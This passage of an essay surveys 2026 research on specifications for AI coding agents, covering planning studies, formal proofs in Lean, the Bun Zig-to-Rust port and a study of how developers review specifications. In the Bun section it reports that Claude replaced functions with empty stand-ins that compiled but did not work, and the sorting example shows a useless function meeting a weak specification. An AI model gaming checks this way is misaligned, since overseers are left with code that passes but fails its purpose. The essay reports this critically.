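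Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with plans in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They had four models each write and update their own plan, which stayed in view throughout the work. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, planning raised the weakest model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without a plan, that model changed no files in 69% of its runs.

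With a plan, the two strongest models solved slightly fewer issues (2.0 and 0.4 points, which could be chance), but their costs fell by about 30%. Much of the saving came from checking their finished edits less. Fan and colleagues consider the skipped checks redundant because success barely changed, but a team that relies on its agent's own checks may want to keep them.

A plan can also give a weaker model the benefit of a stronger model's ability. In *DCAS* (2026), a small model solved 42.8% of its tasks without planning, 48.2% with its own plan, and about 58% with a plan from one of the most capable models available. A strong agent has less to gain from such a plan.

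The format of a specification also seems to matter less for strong models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) gave six models the same software design in five formats, from plain prose to interfaces written in code. An AI judge scored the resulting programs out of ten. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best and worst formats differed by only 0.17 points on average. For the four weaker models, the gap ranged from 0.83 to 2.42 points. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, built 33% of the required web routes from prose and all of them from code interfaces.

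Canedo ran each combination only three times, and the pattern has an exception, because format affected GPT-5 slightly more than it affected the weaker GPT-5-mini. Still, if a strong agent works equally well from any format, the team can choose the one its reviewers find easiest, such as prose that the clinic's nurses can read.

### Specification workflows against direct requests

Those experiments mostly tested plans, formats or specifications that a model wrote for itself. In *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), an agent using the MiniMax-M2.5 model built 32 features in five existing projects, once straight from the request and once through Spec Kit's full workflow of specification, plan and task list. An AI judge gave the direct versions an average of 3.46 out of 5 and the Spec Kit versions 3.51. Spec Kit did better in three projects and worse in two.

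Completed runs took about 14 minutes with the direct request and 24 with Spec Kit. The two methods had different time limits, so Taghavi and Bhavani don't compare these times directly.

The judge's scores may not match what people would prefer. Taghavi and Bhavani also tested a version of the workflow with extra checks against the existing code, which the judge scored higher than the ordinary one. In a blind comparison on six tasks, people preferred the ordinary version by 19 votes to 8, with 33 ties. The system also approved every plan automatically, so the experiment couldn't detect any benefit from a person reading and correcting the plan.

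In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested how much of a specification an agent needs by writing Spec Kit-style specifications for five SWE-Bench Verified tasks, then removing some of their sections. Over 2,700 runs with Kimi K3, cutting a full specification down to a bare user story had no clear effect on how often the agent solved the task, but raised the cost by 29.7%.

In Smékal's experiment, removing the acceptance scenarios increased the agent's steps by 20.1% at the lowest thinking setting but only 2.1% at the highest. This supports the minimal-structure camp, since the model seems to have inferred the missing information when it had more time to think. But the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were too easy to show whether a longer specification helps an agent succeed at difficult ones.

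The best evidence that written guidance still improves strong models' code comes from *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026). Dhuri gave five leading models 50 programming tasks involving money, dates, repeated requests and access control. Each model did every task twice, once from the task description alone and once with the same 267 words of general rules placed before it. One rule forbade ordinary floating-point numbers for money because they can introduce rounding errors. Automatic checks then looked for nine kinds of defect.

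| Model | Defects without the rules | Defects with the rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 85% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 30 | 2 | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 67% |

Dhuri emphasizes that the rules removed the most defects from the models that made the most without them. This is partly arithmetic, because a model with 12 defects can't lose more than 12. The rules cut defects by a large percentage for every model, including the one that made the fewest without them.

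Dhuri designed both the rules and the checks, which covered many of the same mistakes. But Bandit, a security scanner that other people wrote, also found fewer medium or serious problems when the models had the rules (11 against 53). Dhuri didn't test whether the programs worked. Dhuri also didn't try asking the models to reason first, so some of the improvement could have the same cause as in Garg's easy tasks. The models answered each task in a single reply, without the tools a coding agent would use to test its work.

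A typical set of Spec Kit files is much longer than these 267 words, which don't describe any particular feature. Dhuri's results therefore support writing down a few firm rules, but not writing a long specification for every change.

### What a better agent can work out

A specification contains decisions, but also reasoning about questions such as which files to change, what order to work in and which edge cases to test. A capable agent can increasingly do this reasoning itself. In Garg's experiments the model wrote the specification too, so the document contained no new information from people, and it makes sense that a strong model gained little from it.

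The decisions are different because the code might not reveal the reasons for them. The clinic wants a five-minute limit because its nurses share computers. A better agent might find that reason in a policy document, know that medical software often needs short limits, or ask. Each of these makes a good result more likely. But if the agent infers five minutes and doesn't tell anyone, nobody at the clinic has approved the number, even if it is right.

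Dhuri's rules fall in between. The models wrote exact money calculations when told to, but often didn't otherwise. Future models may follow such rules by default, and a team could then drop the rules from its instructions without losing a decision specific to its own work.

As agents improve, people will also give them harder tasks. A model that no longer needs a detailed specification for a small banking service may still need one for a hospital's whole records system. Garg recommends specifications for difficult work with many constraints, when the model is capable but imperfect. Better models would change which tasks benefit from specifications, but wouldn't necessarily eliminate the benefit, and none of these experiments measures how fast that change is happening.

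### What specifications do for the overseer

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) measured how the detail in a specification affects both the code and the people judging it. They asked 72 people who had studied requirements engineering to build a small Python program with ChatGPT. One group wrote no specification. Another filled in a basic template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third used a detailed template that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and ways to choose between equally valid results. Everyone then predicted how their program would do on hidden tests.

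| Specification | Average number of tests failed, out of 33 | Average error in predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 23 points too high |
| Basic template | 19.7 | 6 points too high |
| Detailed template | 11.4 | 22 points too low |

The basic template barely improved the code, but the people who used it were much less overconfident. If that effect is real, a specification can help the overseer even when it does almost nothing for the agent. But the evidence is weak because, after adjustment for other factors, the estimated change in overconfidence ranged from a 29-point fall to a 2-point rise.

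The detailed template made people more cautious. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and results, but these participants' confidence was off by about as much as that of participants who wrote nothing. They trusted the code too little instead of too much. Too little trust is usually safer in software that handles patient records, but it can also make people spend time rechecking good code.

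The participants used GPT-4o, an older model, on tasks designed to take less than an hour. The improvement in their code was no longer statistically significant after Onagh and Nayebi adjusted the analysis and corrected for multiple comparisons. Code from a current model would probably fail fewer tests, which would leave less room for overconfidence. The participants also wrote their own specifications, so people who only approve an agent's draft might be as overconfident as those with no specification.

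Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that planning gave them a clear understanding of how a feature should work before they handed it to an agent. That understanding is no less useful with a more capable agent, but planning becomes easier to skip.

### What people would review without a specification

O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* points out that even if a team stops writing specifications, someone still has to decide whether the software does what people wanted. The team would need something other than a specification to check.

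A team could review the original request, but a request to log nurses out when they walk away doesn't include a time limit. Any later decision might exist only in the conversation with the agent. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) warns that intent recorded only in a chat session is lost when the session ends, so teammates can't review it. The team could save its chats, but a reviewer would have to work out which suggestions the developer finally accepted.

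The code contains the limit but doesn't show who chose it. Reviewing code also brings back the workload that led Jain and others to recommend specifications.

People could try the finished product instead, as Zaninotto prefers, but few nurses would leave a computer idle for half an hour to check the session limit unless they already suspected a problem.

Or the agent could write a short description after finishing the code, as the language model did in Paltenghi and Chandra's study. A nurse could read it, notice the 30-minute limit and object before release. But the description would record what the agent built, and if the nurse missed the limit, the agent's guess would start to look like an agreed requirement.

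Better models could also make specifications easier to review. A strong agent can do without much of what Böckeler and Zaninotto found tedious, including repeated background, file lists and code snippets. For the session rule, the clinic mainly needs to approve three decisions, which a nurse could check in under a minute: the limit is five minutes, automatic page refreshes don't count as activity, and the system keeps any unsaved notes.

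O'Reilly recommends a similar middle course, with enough structure to limit what the agent may do, concrete examples, and automated tests. The risk is that teams will decide what to cut by looking only at the agent's success rate and cost. An agent can build a working logout feature without any of the clinic's three decisions, so by those measures the decisions would seem as unnecessary as the task list.

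## The case for specifications a machine can check

A team that cuts its specification down to a few decisions could write them in a form that a program can check. Some researchers want human oversight to rest on such statements instead of prose. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research credits Spec Kit with making requirements easier to trace, but objects that its specifications are still informal, so no program can reliably check code against them. Lahiri would have an AI system translate what the user wants into checkable statements, a process called intent formalization.

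Suppose someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one copy of the 2 or drop both. A language model will implement one version without checking which is wanted, but a single test with the expected output makes that clear.

Tests are the simplest statements of this kind. *Contracts* are conditions that the program checks every time it runs. Language models can write useful contracts. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, AI-written contracts caught one in eight. Formal specifications go further, because a program can prove that code satisfies them for every possible input. Some specifications are complete enough for a conventional generator to produce the code, much as Cabot prefers. Lahiri cites 3DGen, in which agents translated prose standards for 20 network formats into a small specification language, and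 a generator then produced provably correct code to read them.

Others argue for proof in particular. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification, an AI system writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program checks the proof. De Moura, the chief architect of Lean (a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs), makes a similar argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He complained that nobody had formally verified a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks.

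### Tests that come from examples

With TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, people judge examples instead of a document. A language model writes several candidate programs from the user's request. TiCoder then looks for inputs on which the candidates produce different results and shows the user a possible result for each input. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't fit the answers.

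For a function that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might show the user the inputs [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2], to approve or reject. A user who rejects the output has decided that the result shouldn't contain repeats, perhaps without having thought about them before.

In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less demanding. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it measured whether people judged the code correctly, which few studies of specifications do.

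The clinic could use the same method for its session rule. If one candidate program counts automatic page refreshes as activity and another doesn't, the tool could ask a nurse whether an abandoned computer that keeps fetching messages should stay logged in. The nurse could answer without reading any code. But if every candidate makes the same mistake, as sometimes happened in Ron and colleagues' experiment, there is no difference between them to trigger a question.

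Tests also cover only the cases somebody included. A program could end a session correctly in a test that moves the clock forward 31 minutes, yet fail on the night the clocks change. A proof can cover every case, provided it proves the right statement.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies it as "the output is in order". In a more formal notation:

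```
for all positions i < j in the output:
    output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

An agent could satisfy this with a function that ignores its input:

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list contains no pair of elements that could be in the wrong order, so the statement is true of this function for every input. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that the code meets the specification, even though the code is useless.

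The specification needs a clause connecting the output to the input. Requiring the two lists to have the same length isn't enough, because a function could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. Nor is it enough to require every input value to appear in the output, because 2, 1, 2 could then become 1, 2. The missing clause is that each value must appear exactly as often in the output as in the input:

```
for every value v:
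    count(v, output) = count(v, input)
```

With both clauses, the only acceptable result of sorting 2, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 2. The specification is now complete for numbers. But if the clinic sorts appointments by time, the specification allows two patients with nine o'clock appointments to appear in either order. Someone who knows the clinic has to decide whether that order matters.

Experts make the same mistake with real specifications. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements function in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists, and none to appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, because nothing requires the function to include the elements the lists share. The corrected specification requires a value to be in the result if and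 only if it is in both lists.

An automated check found that error by testing two properties. A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects wrong ones. A program measures completeness by taking an example with a known answer, changing the answer, and counting how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects. For the input 3, 1, 2, the wrong answers might be 1, 3, 2; 1, 2, 4; and an empty list. The one-clause sorting specification rejects only the first, so it scores one out of three, while the two-clause version rejects all three.

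Across the evaluation, these checks found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed. But the method needs correct examples to start from, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately confirm that a specification is right.

### What a proof removes and what it leaves

A part of Lean called the kernel checks each small logical step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof that a program sorts correctly, nobody has to read the program or test it on thousands of lists to find out whether it meets the specification. This could save people who review AI-written code a lot of work, but they would still have to check that the proved statement describes what the program should do and that its assumptions hold.

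Lean's reference manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It advises people to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. In the strictest check, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves it. People still have to trust the checking software and their own statement.

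The checking software can have faults. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel allowed an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could defeat even comparator when comparator used only Lean's own kernel, but an independently written checker didn't have the same bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof, which exploited a fault outside the kernel, though a reader could detect it from the proof's list of assumptions. These faults matter, but many people use the same checker and have a reason to find them, while far fewer will look for a mistake in one clinic's session rule.

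Companies already use software with machine-checked proofs. SampCert generates the random noise that an Amazon service adds to statistics to protect people's privacy (Lean's developers, 2026). Its proof is more than 12,000 lines long. A separate tool translates the Lean code into the deployed program, so Amazon has to trust that tool as well as the proof.

### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three distributed systems that researchers had verified: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to coordinate. By reading code and running tests, Fonseca's team found 16 bugs that the proofs had not ruled out, some of which crashed servers or produced incorrect results.

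The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and operating system. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Known bugs in unverified distributed systems did include protocol errors, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, but the unproved parts still needed ordinary review.

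Derek M. Jones (2017) objected in a mailing-list thread about the study that a fair comparison would give other bug-finding methods the same resources and see which method produced the most reliable software. His objection is reasonable if the study is taken as proof that verification is worth the resources it takes, but it doesn't change the study's finding about where the bugs were.

An AI-written program produced a similar result in 2026. Over about a week, AI agents converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the central property of the new version, lean-zip. Compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) returns the original. The theorem takes four lines in de Moura's slides, while the proof, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk, runs to 32,000.

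Those four lines need careful reading. A requirement in ordinary language would probably leave out the size limit. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Lean-zip also passed zlib's tests, which gives some evidence about behaviour the theorem doesn't cover.

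In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes giving lean-zip's code to an AI agent without telling it that the code had been verified. The agent ran the code on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had written a theorem about. The file could specify an enormous size for its contents, and the program would try to reserve that much memory.

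A proof that the clinic's server ends sessions on time would leave similar gaps. The server might end the session while the nurse's screen still shows a patient's record. Anyone passing by could read it, even though the program met its specification.

### Whether people can judge AI-written formal specifications

If agents write the formal specifications too, people have to judge statements in a notation that few of them know. The evidence on how well they do this is thin.

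*SpecSyn* (2026) tested a system that writes formal specifications for C programs. Seventeen graduate students trained in the notation rated how well the specifications captured what the programs were for, and they rated SpecSyn's about the same as the reference versions. This suggests that the AI-written specifications were readable and plausible, but the students didn't have to find errors. Experts had also called the faulty Dafny specification "strong", so a good rating may not mean much.

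In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote Dafny specifications with and without an AI tool. With the tool, they succeeded on 18 of 21 tasks. But the researchers had supplied tests that would pass only if the specification was correct. A team working on new software has no such tests unless someone who understands the requirement writes them.

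Human-written formal specifications aren't a dependable standard either. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tested AI-written and human-written specifications with an automated validation procedure. The AI-written ones passed for 36.0% of the problems and the human-written ones for 30.5%. The AI figure combines the best results from several models, so it overstates what one model would achieve. People and models succeeded on largely different problems, which suggests that comparing their specifications could expose mistakes in both.

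*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers published up to April 2026. It concludes that language models are good at producing valid notation and repairing it but have trouble getting the meaning right, so many of the systems still rely on people to check the result. A proof checker will reject invalid notation by itself, which leaves people to catch the errors that can only be found by understanding the specification's purpose.

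An agent that writes the specification from finished code may copy the code's mistakes into it, and a proof would then show only that the code matches a faulty specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies this problem by giving models both a requirement and code that may be wrong. A proof is useful for oversight only if the specification comes from the requirement.

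Teams can reduce the reading by choosing broader statements. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen rule about a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. Some useful properties also apply to almost any system. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote the requirements for an underwater vehicle by hand, and agents generated the other models. A checker then confirmed that the vehicle's control software couldn't deadlock, or get stuck with no possible next step. People can see why that matters without knowing much about underwater vehicles. But a system that can't deadlock can still follow a wrong requirement.

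### One line of mathematics and one business rule

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little a person may need to read when the statement is simple. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and checking its 129 pages took months.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, in August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced a proof of the theorem that a computer could check. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, explains that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard assumptions.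 The Comparator tool confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

A person who wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore read one line and ignore the other 13 million. The agents wrote some false intermediate statements, and other agents caught several of them early. Even a badly chosen intermediate statement wouldn't change what the final theorem means, because the proof still has to reach the line that a person wrote.

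Some mathematicians already prefer this division of work. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes reading an AI-written mathematical document and missing a mistake that an AI system later found. When a colleague sent him another AI-written argument of 12 pages, he declined to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later.

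The clinic's session rule is about as short as Fermat's theorem, and a developer could formalize it like this:

```
if 30 minutes have passed since lastActivity(session),
then the session has ended
```

A website that logged everyone out immediately would satisfy this rule, so the developer needs a second clause that keeps active sessions open, like the clause that connected the sorted list to its input. The developer also has to define `lastActivity`, which exposes the question about automatic page refreshes. This is an advantage over prose, but an agent could answer the question without asking a nurse, and the notation would not show that the limit should have been five minutes.

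The mathematical statement is easier to validate because its terms have settled meanings. Mathematicians agree on what positive whole numbers and powers are, and they have been reading the same claim for more than three centuries. The meaning of "activity" depends on what the clinic needs, and nurses and security staff may disagree about that. A new regulation or a change in how the nurses share computers could also make the rule wrong later. And the clinic has hundreds of rules rather than a single final theorem, so someone has to validate each one that matters.

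Mathematics isn't always this easy to validate. A theorem about more specialized objects may depend on many definitions, and Lean's manual advises readers with doubts to investigate every definition. And some business rules, such as a maximum payment, are simple and exact.

Other rules deliberately leave room for judgement. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) had people rate specifications that AI systems had drawn from food-safety regulations. The specifications used the same Given-When-Then pattern as OpenSpec's session scenario. Most of the regulations contained measurable limits or concrete duties, and the paper warns that laws based on broad principles, discretion or exceptions fit the pattern less naturally. A clinic could test whether a session ends after five minutes, but it would struggle to test for "reasonable protection of patient records" without first deciding what is reasonable.

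### An old program as the reference for a new one

People who already have a program that does what they want can require its replacement to behave the same way, without describing all of that behaviour in a new document.

Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, is a large example. Much of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 Claude agents working at once. Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude.

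The main test was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript and tested Bun's behavior from the outside, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in making the port possible. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the port only after every test passed on all supported platforms. By Bun's count, the agents skipped or deleted none of the tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

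The old code also served as a reference. Claude agents compared the new files with the Zig originals to find differences in behaviour. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies and read a lot of the code side by side, so the port reduced human code review but did not eliminate it.

Earlier in the project, Sumner had used a simpler check, asking for code that would compile. Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but, like the sorting function that returned an empty list, didn't do the job. Sumner changed the instructions, and the later tests required the functions to work.

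Even with more than a million checks, the port introduced 19 known bugs that weren't in the original, all of which the Bun team has fixed. In one case, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a debugging check. Zig always ran that line, but Rust removed the check from release versions, so a feature that reloads edited files sometimes broke. In another, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests hadn't covered either case.

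The old program can also be wrong. The agents copied an indexing error from the Zig code, and the smaller filename limit made it easier to trigger. People have to decide which old behaviour to preserve and which to correct.

Ladybird, a web browser project, has also used this approach. It began its AI-assisted move to Rust with its JavaScript engine, partly because that component had extensive tests, according to Willison. Teams with few tests could compare the outputs of the old and new programs, but they would still need inputs that exercise the behaviour they care about.

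Both Bun and a JavaScript engine have users who have spent years finding where the software goes wrong. The clinic's old website may have no record of its errors. If nobody ever complained about its 30-minute limit, agents could reproduce the limit exactly and pass every comparison, and the tests would keep passing even after the clinic changed its rule.

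## Where human effort has gone and who reads the specifications

Supporters of specification-first development expect people to read specifications closely enough to catch mistakes such as the clinic's 30-minute limit. The best evidence on whether people do comes from *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, a study by Shyam Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google.

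Agarwal and colleagues analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments and interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026. Eight were tool makers, who had released a specification tool of their own, and the other 13 were tool users. The team also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and counted Kiro's files separately because they have different names. They selected 266 of these repositories for closer study. Each had at least ten stars, an open-source licence and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) that changed its specifications.

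The interviewees volunteered, so they are probably keener on the method than most developers. The study's appendix lists who raised each point. Counts from those lists show how many people mentioned something, but others may have experienced it without saying so.

### More of the work is planning

Fourteen of the 21 interviewees raised the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. One complained that planning used 80% of their tokens. A team on Reddit found that specification-first runs took about twice as long as direct requests and used two to three times as many tokens.

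Planning takes people's time as well. Ten interviewees said the method added time, and one called writing the code "the easiest part right now". Seven said specifications saved tokens or rework later. Seven also reported faster delivery, but interviewees attributed the speed to AI rather than to the specifications.

Tool makers and tool users differed over how much work checking takes. Five interviewees, four of them tool makers, said that specifications reduced the effort of reviewing. Six, five of them tool users, complained of heavier review loads and larger code changes. Two people said both. One user said that checking the code still "requires the same number of hours".

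These accounts partly support the prediction that effort saved on writing would be spent on checking. But nobody timed the interviewees, so the study can't show whether the total hours for a finished change rose or fell.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers oversee agents from configuration and planning through verification. One reason to plan first, according to a developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), is that code based on "your own specification is a lot less effort to review". That advantage may be smaller when an agent drafts the specification, as was the case for nearly everyone Agarwal's team interviewed. People wrote specifications by hand mainly for the most uncertain work.

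Eighteen interviewees thought specifications made their agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of specifications from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit concluded after months of use that "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Nine interviewees said that drafting a specification, or reading the agent's draft, helped them work out what they wanted.

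Agarwal and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate the benefit of clearer thinking from the benefit of better instructions. Some developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, some would write one and withhold it, and some would write none. If withholding the document made no difference, the benefit would come from the thinking.

### Large features, but rarely small fixes

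Most practitioners used specifications selectively, commonly skipping them for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts. One interviewee said of urgent repairs to a live product that "there is no time for spec-driven development".

An estimated 82.0% of the specifications in the repositories describe new features and 16.5% describe bug fixes, with some counted under both. This supports the prediction that use would narrow to certain kinds of work. The study didn't count work done without a specification, so these figures don't measure how often teams write one for a feature or a fix.

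Tool users mostly decided whether to write a specification by the size of the task, while some interviewees decided by risk. These rules can conflict. Reducing the clinic's session limit from 30 minutes to five changes only one number, so a team that decides by size would probably skip the specification. But a team that decides by risk might write one, because an unattended computer exposes patients' records. None of the interviewees described a rule that their whole team followed.

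Many projects that tried a tool made little use of it. Among repositories that used a recognized tool and had at least ten stars, 29.9% had no more than one commit touching a specification. Of the 1,031 that also had an open-source licence and met the study's other basic conditions, 266 (about a quarter) had at least ten such commits. For Kiro, 13 out of 171 did.

This resembles the gap between buying CASE tools and using them, but it is weaker evidence that people gave up. The team collected the files in July 2026, and developers had added 92% of the specifications in the main collection that year, so many projects had only had a few months to continue. A single commit can also contain several finished specifications, and some teams delete theirs after use. Researchers would need to follow the same projects for longer to test the prediction that adoption would exceed sustained use.

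Five interviewees, four of whom had introduced the method themselves, met resistance in their teams. Tool users blamed tool setup, unfamiliarity with the command line, and colleagues' anxiety that agents would take over part of their jobs. Tool makers thought that teams saw adopting the method as a choice of software, when it required them to change how they worked together. One interviewee had enjoyed using the method alone but found that "you need the whole team to switch".

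Only one of the four interviewees whose organizations had adopted the method as a process reported resistance. By contrast, model-driven engineering (MDE) programmes tended to struggle when senior management imposed them. But the four interviewees had volunteered to discuss specifications, and colleagues who resented specifications were unlikely to volunteer.

### What readers have to get through

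In both OpenSpec and Spec Kit, technical detail is supposed to go in a separate design or plan rather than in the specification. But 77.6% of the specifications in the 266 repositories contain implementation detail, and in 58.2% it fills at least a section. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. These figures come from a sample of 1,000 documents classified by a language model, which had to quote the text supporting each classification.

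Some users added detail where they didn't trust the agent to find a good solution, and others supplied facts it couldn't infer, such as how the company's internal systems exchange data. The detail may help the agent, but it makes the document harder to review for anyone who doesn't program. At the clinic, a nurse looking for the session limit might have to find it among database fields and library versions.

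Most of the specifications are short enough to read, however. The median length is 1,286 words for Spec Kit, 877 for Kiro and 527 for OpenSpec's main specifications. At 100 words a minute, the pace Monperrus recommended, the median Spec Kit specification would take about 13 minutes to read.

Excluding OpenSpec's records of individual changes, the median repository held 19 specifications, with a median length of 673 words. Reading 19 documents of that length would take a little over two hours, not counting the separate plans, designs and task lists. Length could therefore explain why people don't keep a whole project's specifications in mind, but it is a weaker explanation for skimming the one they are about to approve.

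### Most users skim or leave the reading to agents

Agarwal and colleagues classified how 19 of the 21 interviewees reviewed specifications.

| How they reviewed specifications | Tool makers | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Read them in full | 4 | 3 |
| Read parts or skimmed | 1 | 6 |
| Left the review mainly to agents | 1 | 4 |
| Not classified | 2 | 0 |

Ten of the 13 tool users didn't read the whole document. One of them said that long, agent-written specifications were hard to read and that human attention was the bottleneck.

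The three tool users who read the specifications in full worked in organizations that had adopted the method as a process. In one, a technical lead approved each specification, and in another, several people each reviewed a section. The third person's team had written formal requirements before it used agents. A fourth organization had also adopted the method this way, but the interviewee there left most of the review to agents, with some help from a more senior engineer. Agarwal's team therefore warns that the setting may matter as much as whether someone makes tools or uses them.

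Specifications sometimes reach people who wouldn't read code. A product owner, the person who decides what a product should do, told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing". Three interviewees described this kind of shared understanding between developers and other staff. Developer-only teams gained less, and for some of them the specification was just one more document to review.

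Ten interviewees approved the specification and then let agents build the software with little supervision, much as supporters of specification review recommend. Reading the specification should have been their main point of human control, but only three read specifications in full. Three read parts of them, three left the review mainly to agents, and the study doesn't classify the tenth. They relied on tests, automated checks and reviewing agents to catch what they had missed.

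Agents can be useful reviewers. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* gives a specification to a second model when a feature is tricky, and finds that "surprisingly often, this greatly improves my plan". In *The Work Behind Delegation*, developers handed review to agents more than any other part of supervision. Some still looked at the work after several rounds of agent review, because they thought people and agents caught different kinds of error.

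### Why repository records don't measure reading

The public repositories contain few signs that more than one person works on a specification. Nearly all the specification files (98.3%) have a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person has ever changed a specification. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to particular lines of specifications, and people wrote the other 545. Only 112 of the human comments started a discussion, all of them in 31 repositories. Of the 266 repositories, 210 had no line comments.

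These figures do not prove that nobody reads the documents, because reading a file leaves no trace on GitHub. A developer can study the agent's draft, correct it in conversation and save the result in one commit, and the repository will show one author and no comments. Colleagues can discuss the draft in a meeting or a chat. Line comments appear only when a specification goes through a pull request, and some projects add theirs without one.

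The single-author figure partly reflects how the tools store files. When OpenSpec moves a finished change to its archive, the history that the researchers retrieved restarts there. 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit, so they could hardly have a second recorded author. Popular open-source projects may also differ from the companies where interviewees described team review.

The records can also overstate how much review took place, because somebody who replies "fixed" to a bot's comment may not have read the rest of the specification. Still, the figures show that people rarely discuss specifications publicly in these projects, which matters to an outsider who wants evidence of a review.

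### A course where agents wrote the specifications

Students in one software course had to keep a much fuller record. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students at a Latin American university who had one week to build and publish an application with coding agents. The pairs had to write a dated specification for each part of the system before its code, and label every commit to show whether an agent had produced it.

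The assignment was meant to make students plan before asking for code, but agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications. Students declared only three (1%) as handwritten, and the origin of the other 30% is unknown. One prompt was just "you can write the spec". Another was a 66-word request for a specification of every part of an application.

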